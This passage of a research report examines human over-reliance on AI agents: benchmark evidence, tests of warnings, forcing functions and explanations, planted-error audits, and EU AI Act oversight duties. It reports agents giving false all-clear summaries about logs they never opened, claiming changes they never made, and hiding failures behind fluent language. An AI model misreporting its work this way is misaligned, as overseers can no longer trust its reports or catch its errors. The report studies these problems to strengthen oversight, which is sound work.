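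Of the scores in *CollabBench*, the affective ones depend most on judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the partner, rates the agent and is one of the models tested, so its ratings may favour a style it would use itself. The researchers say that human calibration remains essential, particularly for empathy and trustfulness, but that annotating whole games is expensive. Kim and colleagues raise the related concern that language models may be too generous when judging whether a team has reached its goals, given how much failing work they approve as Verifiers.

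### Whether teamwork with agents predicts teamwork with people

Khatua and colleagues suggest that cooperating with people and cooperating with other agents depend on the same basic abilities. This is plausible for some abilities. An agent that reports a change it never made will mislead any partner, and one that never opens a colleague's list will miss the same problems whether a person or another agent wrote it. But none of these benchmarks has tested whether models that work well with other agents also work well with people. Wu and colleagues leave teams with real people to future work.

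An agent could rank higher or lower with human partners than with simulated ones. People may make up for an agent's weaknesses, as the puzzle players did by learning its tile numbers and the real people in Collaborative Gym did by making sure that every task got finished. They may also put in less effort than another agent would. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to an AI. An agent that waits for its partner to correct it could do well with a simulated partner that always objects, but badly with a manager who is too tired to object.

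The user study in *CollabBench* comes closest to testing whether benchmark results match results with people. People preferred the version that the simulation had also favoured, but all three versions came from the same small model, and one had been trained to please a partner. A stronger test would have people work with many different models and compare the results with the models' benchmark scores. Even with all 19 models from the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, the estimate would be imprecise, since a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.78.

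### Pleasant agents and uncaught errors

An agent could score well on most of these benchmarks and still lead people to over-rely on it. Penny's message about the travel line is clear, prompt and considerate, so a judge who saw only the conversation would probably rate it highly despite the missing tax. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about CooperBench, reports that the agents' fluent language often hid failures instead of resolving them. In its example, one agent warns that a plan will cause a conflict, and its partner politely acknowledges the warning but carries on with the plan.

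The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark measures one kind of misleading reassurance. In an additional experiment, Wu and colleagues asked models to review teammates' test logs, one of which had entries missing. They counted a false all-clear when a model opened only some of the logs, did not report the missing entries and still made a claim about every log. A manager who received such a report would have no reason to open the logs herself. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates, but did so in 21% of runs with eight teammates and 74% with sixteen. In one run, Opus opened four logs and reported on all sixteen. Gemini 4 Argon gave a false all-clear in 6% of runs with sixteen teammates, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log in every run.

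A test like this can measure how often an agent claims more in its summary than it checked, but not whether a person would notice. Few of the benchmarks collect any evidence on whether people notice.

| Benchmark | Partners of the model under test | Evidence on whether a person caught the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common-ground puzzle | One real person | Partial: it records corrections and wrong final patterns, but a wrong pattern may be the person's own mistake |
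| CooperBench | Another agent | None, because the people in it worked with each other |
| *CollabBench* | A simulated person, and 15 real people in a separate study | None: the study with people recorded steps and ratings |
| TeamBench | Other agents, and one real person in 17 sessions | Partial: it records whether the person approved work that failed a check |
| Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark | A scripted teammate and other agents | None |

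TeamBench comes closest to a benchmark of agents as partners for people, but it doesn't seed errors at a known rate or record what the person would have decided alone. In its sessions with agents, people gave the AI Planner and Executor average ratings of 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for usefulness, quality and trust, although most of the work they approved had failed a check. Such a benchmark could report these ratings for each model next to the share of seeded errors that people found. If a new version of Penny raised the ratings but lowered the share of errors found, its manager would like it more but have more reason to open the quotes.

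## What reduces over-reliance

A remedy can make people better at telling bad advice from good, or it can make them reject more of both. Suppose a stern warning before the test on 100 supplier quotes led Penny's manager to reject four more of the agent's wrong answers, but also eight more of its right ones. The manager's over-reliance rate would fall from 70% to 50%, but she would get 76 answers right instead of 80. Researchers testing a remedy therefore have to report how often people accept good advice as well as bad.

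### Before the advice

General training in AI has not reliably protected people from over-reliance. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of it and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. Some knowledge of AI may even increase over-reliance. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, one of 35 studies reviewed in Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), 9,000 people classified aircraft with an AI's help. People who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to appropriate reliance. The experiment didn't train anyone, so it can't show that a short course would make sceptics rely on AI too much, but it is a reason to test whether courses reduce over-reliance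 before depending on them.

Knowledge of the work looks more useful than knowledge of AI. In a small study of loan decisions by Dikmen and Burns, non-experts relied less on an AI's wrong predictions when the researchers gave them knowledge about lending. Penny's manager might gain more from an hour learning how suppliers quote tax than from an hour learning about language models.

Warnings are easier to provide than training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a University of Deusto study, tested whether warnings stop people from following an AI's errors and from repeating them later without the AI. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, which depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave recommendations on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one type. Participants then classified 25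 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
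| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about errors made roughly half as many as people who read nothing. Stating the same accuracy in two different ways made no significant difference. The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and the warning had almost no protective effect while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

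Where the warnings worked, they seem to have helped people tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones, since warned participants made almost no additional errors on samples that the AI got right. The task probably made this easier, because anyone who looked at the cells could usually see the answer. Knowing how often the AI erred was not enough to prevent over-reliance. In the first experiment, people who had received no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% against a true 17%, but followed its wrong recommendations most often.

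People may learn more from seeing an agent fail than from reading that it can fail. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what the system could do. Showing the manager that Penny handles travel well and tax badly would give her a reason to rely on Penny more for travel than for tax, whereas showing her a series of failures might just discourage her from using Penny.

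A stronger approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they can accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three, in which people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. From pictures of meals, the 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI identified it correctly in 75% of cases. The comparison group saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with a simple explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty.

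| | No AI | AI with simple explanation or uncertainty | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy, because people also made less use of good advice. When the advice was good, they chose the right ingredient in about 72% of cases under the simple designs and about 67% under forcing (calculated from the table). Gains when the AI was wrong therefore raised overall accuracy by about 5 points, and losses when it was right lowered it by about 4. In signal detection terms, people became a little better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) and less inclined to accept advice in general (their bias toward accepting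 it fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.2).

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but did not like or trust them significantly less. People who liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On a stricter measure, which required participants to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to replace, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking.

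Answering first also takes time. If the manager needed five minutes to estimate each of Penny's forty lines, she would spend three hours and twenty minutes before opening the draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested less demanding exercises. The 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to predict what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. In Penny's plan, one assumption might be that all nine suppliers quote prices in the same way.

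People who looked for assumptions over-relied least, and significantly less than people who answered the "what if" questions (p = 0.008). They did not differ significantly from people who answered no questions, so the trial doesn't clearly show that the prompts work better than no prompts. Doing both exercises brought no extra benefit. A statistical model that adjusted for individual differences ranked the assumptions group last for accuracy, but it also reversed the order of every other group, and of tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

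The prompts did not noticeably increase mental workload. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though they were less effective. Only 45 people completed the assumptions version, against 60 in the group without questions. Since Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in turn, about a quarter of those who got the assumptions version must have dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with.

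### With the advice

Explanations often make all of an AI's advice more convincing, including the bad advice they are supposed to help people notice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge beer and book reviews and answer law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, even when an expert wrote them.

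The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and admission questions when it was wrong. Explaining wrong answers didn't reduce accuracy on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

Vasconcelos et al. explain such results by how much effort it takes to check the AI's answers. In their first study, 340 people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's route highlighted, and a wrong route always passed through a wall. The highlighting made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze alone took much longer than following the highlighted route.

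A person can check advice by redoing the task or by using the explanation, and will sensibly choose whichever is cheaper. She will check at all only if

value of checking > cost of the cheaper method

If one line in forty is wrong and an error would cost £50, checking a line is worth about £1.13 to Penny's company. Opening the quote and working out the price takes the manager five minutes, or £3 of her time, so she should skip the check. If Penny showed the sentence "prices exclude tax" beside the figure, the manager could check it in twenty seconds, or 20p of her time. A fluent paragraph about how Penny reached £60,000 would save no time, because the manager would still have to open the quote to verify it.

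*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, a forecast of next year's travel costs is hard to check even with an explanation.

When people can't easily check an AI's answer, they may use its explanation as a shortcut. In a study of 92 radiologists that Romeo and Conti describe, heatmaps on mammograms improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because doctors concentrated on the highlighted areas. Other studies in the review found that complex explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations alone are often insufficient and that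 designers should get people to verify the AI's answers. Their review only loosely supports this conclusion because it did not pool effect sizes and excluded conference papers, where much of this research appears.

An AI can state how unsure it is so that people know where to be careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research in which verbal expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance. The Rel-A.I. experiment also showed that wording affects how much people rely on an AI, but stated uncertainty improves decisions only if the AI is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Penny, for example, expressed doubt about the wrong line. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence scores before using them, because the raw scores matched its accuracy poorly.

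A general disclaimer gives users even less information, because it is the same for every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer modelled on those of real chatbots, and warns that the disclaimer's effect may not last in long-term use.

When people see arguments for both sides, they have a reason to doubt the AI, but they still have to work out whether it is wrong and, if so, find a better answer. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that covered the AI's two most likely answers when it was unsure and only its preferred answer otherwise. People became less likely to agree with the AI on the uncertain cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, much as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

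### After the advice

Some remedies act after the agent has finished, such as requiring a second person's approval. In the simulated teams, approval steps combined with a shared memory appeared to help, but real approvers get tired. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend leaving tasks that need no judgement to software. For example, a program could search all nine quotes for wording about tax equally thoroughly every month.

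Evidence is mixed on whether making people responsible for the result reduces over-reliance. Romeo and Conti's review includes an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, and those who checked more decided more accurately. Emphasising their responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked. In a 2000 study that predates the work covered by the review, Skitka and colleagues found that people held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors. A reminder of responsibility may have less effect than the expectation that someone will examine the results, and a study of 93 people could have missed a modest effect.

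Audits with planted errors create that expectation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes, which they call canaries, into an agent's work and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors may also keep people checking, because their checks find errors more often. If the company added one wrong line to each of Penny's forty-line budgets, the manager would find an error about once in every 22 lines checked instead of once in 44.

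The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of it. The audit would also be slow to measure how often one person catches errors. After a year, the manager would have faced 12 planted errors, and if she caught six, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Pooling results across a department would give a useful figure much sooner. Someone must also remove every planted error before the company acts on the budget.

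### Whether agent design weakens oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents undermines the people who are supposed to oversee them. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and its interface presents them in a form suited more to the agent's processing than to the user's attention. Users therefore fall back on shortcuts, as when experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Users also lose the skill and understanding of the situation they need to step in, as Bainbridge warned.

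According to this argument, training on user approval can also create a feedback loop. Developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users approve the results. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading further, and the developer trains on that approval, the next agent may produce summaries that are more confident and even easier to skim.

The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Many experiments show that people check too little, but results from the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether experts lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility they have not observed. Their concern is reasonable because people tend to prefer models that agree with them.

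Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers would set limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement, and would present related changes together. Organisations would rotate reviewers, give them breaks, have them regularly do the job without AI, and ensure that nobody gives an approval they would benefit from. They could also track whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measure. For example, a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it.

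One objection is that human checking adds little when an agent is reliable, and may even make the work worse. Vasconcelos et al. note that when an AI is much better than people at a task, removing the person would give the highest score. Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 of Penny's lines, of which 25 are wrong. If she corrects half of the wrong lines but spoils 2% of the right ones, she removes about 12 errors and adds about 20. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

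share of right lines spoiled ÷ share of wrong lines corrected < error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

For Penny, the right-hand side is 1/39. A manager who corrects half the errors therefore adds more errors than she removes if she spoils more than 1.3% of the correct lines. That limit would be even lower with a more accurate agent.

However, the calculation gives every error the same weight, although one missing tax charge can outweigh dozens of small slips. It also assumes that the manager changes every line she doubts, when she could open the quote or ask the supplier first, which would prevent most of the damage. Mitchell and colleagues address a related objection, that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. They point out that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules require oversight anyway, but they concede part of the point by proposing to reserve approvals for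 decisions that need judgement. With a reliable agent, a few careful checks where errors are expensive make more sense than a quick look at everything.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

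The Article requires providers to make this awareness possible, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers have to catch. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't specify what adequate supervision is or what skills overseers need. In their third experiment, participants who had just read that AI can be biased still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations. A similar notice from a provider would make overseers aware of the problem but do little to prevent it.

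These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the second to AI built into regulated products. Penny's budget would probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that helped decide promotions would come under Article 14 from December 2027.
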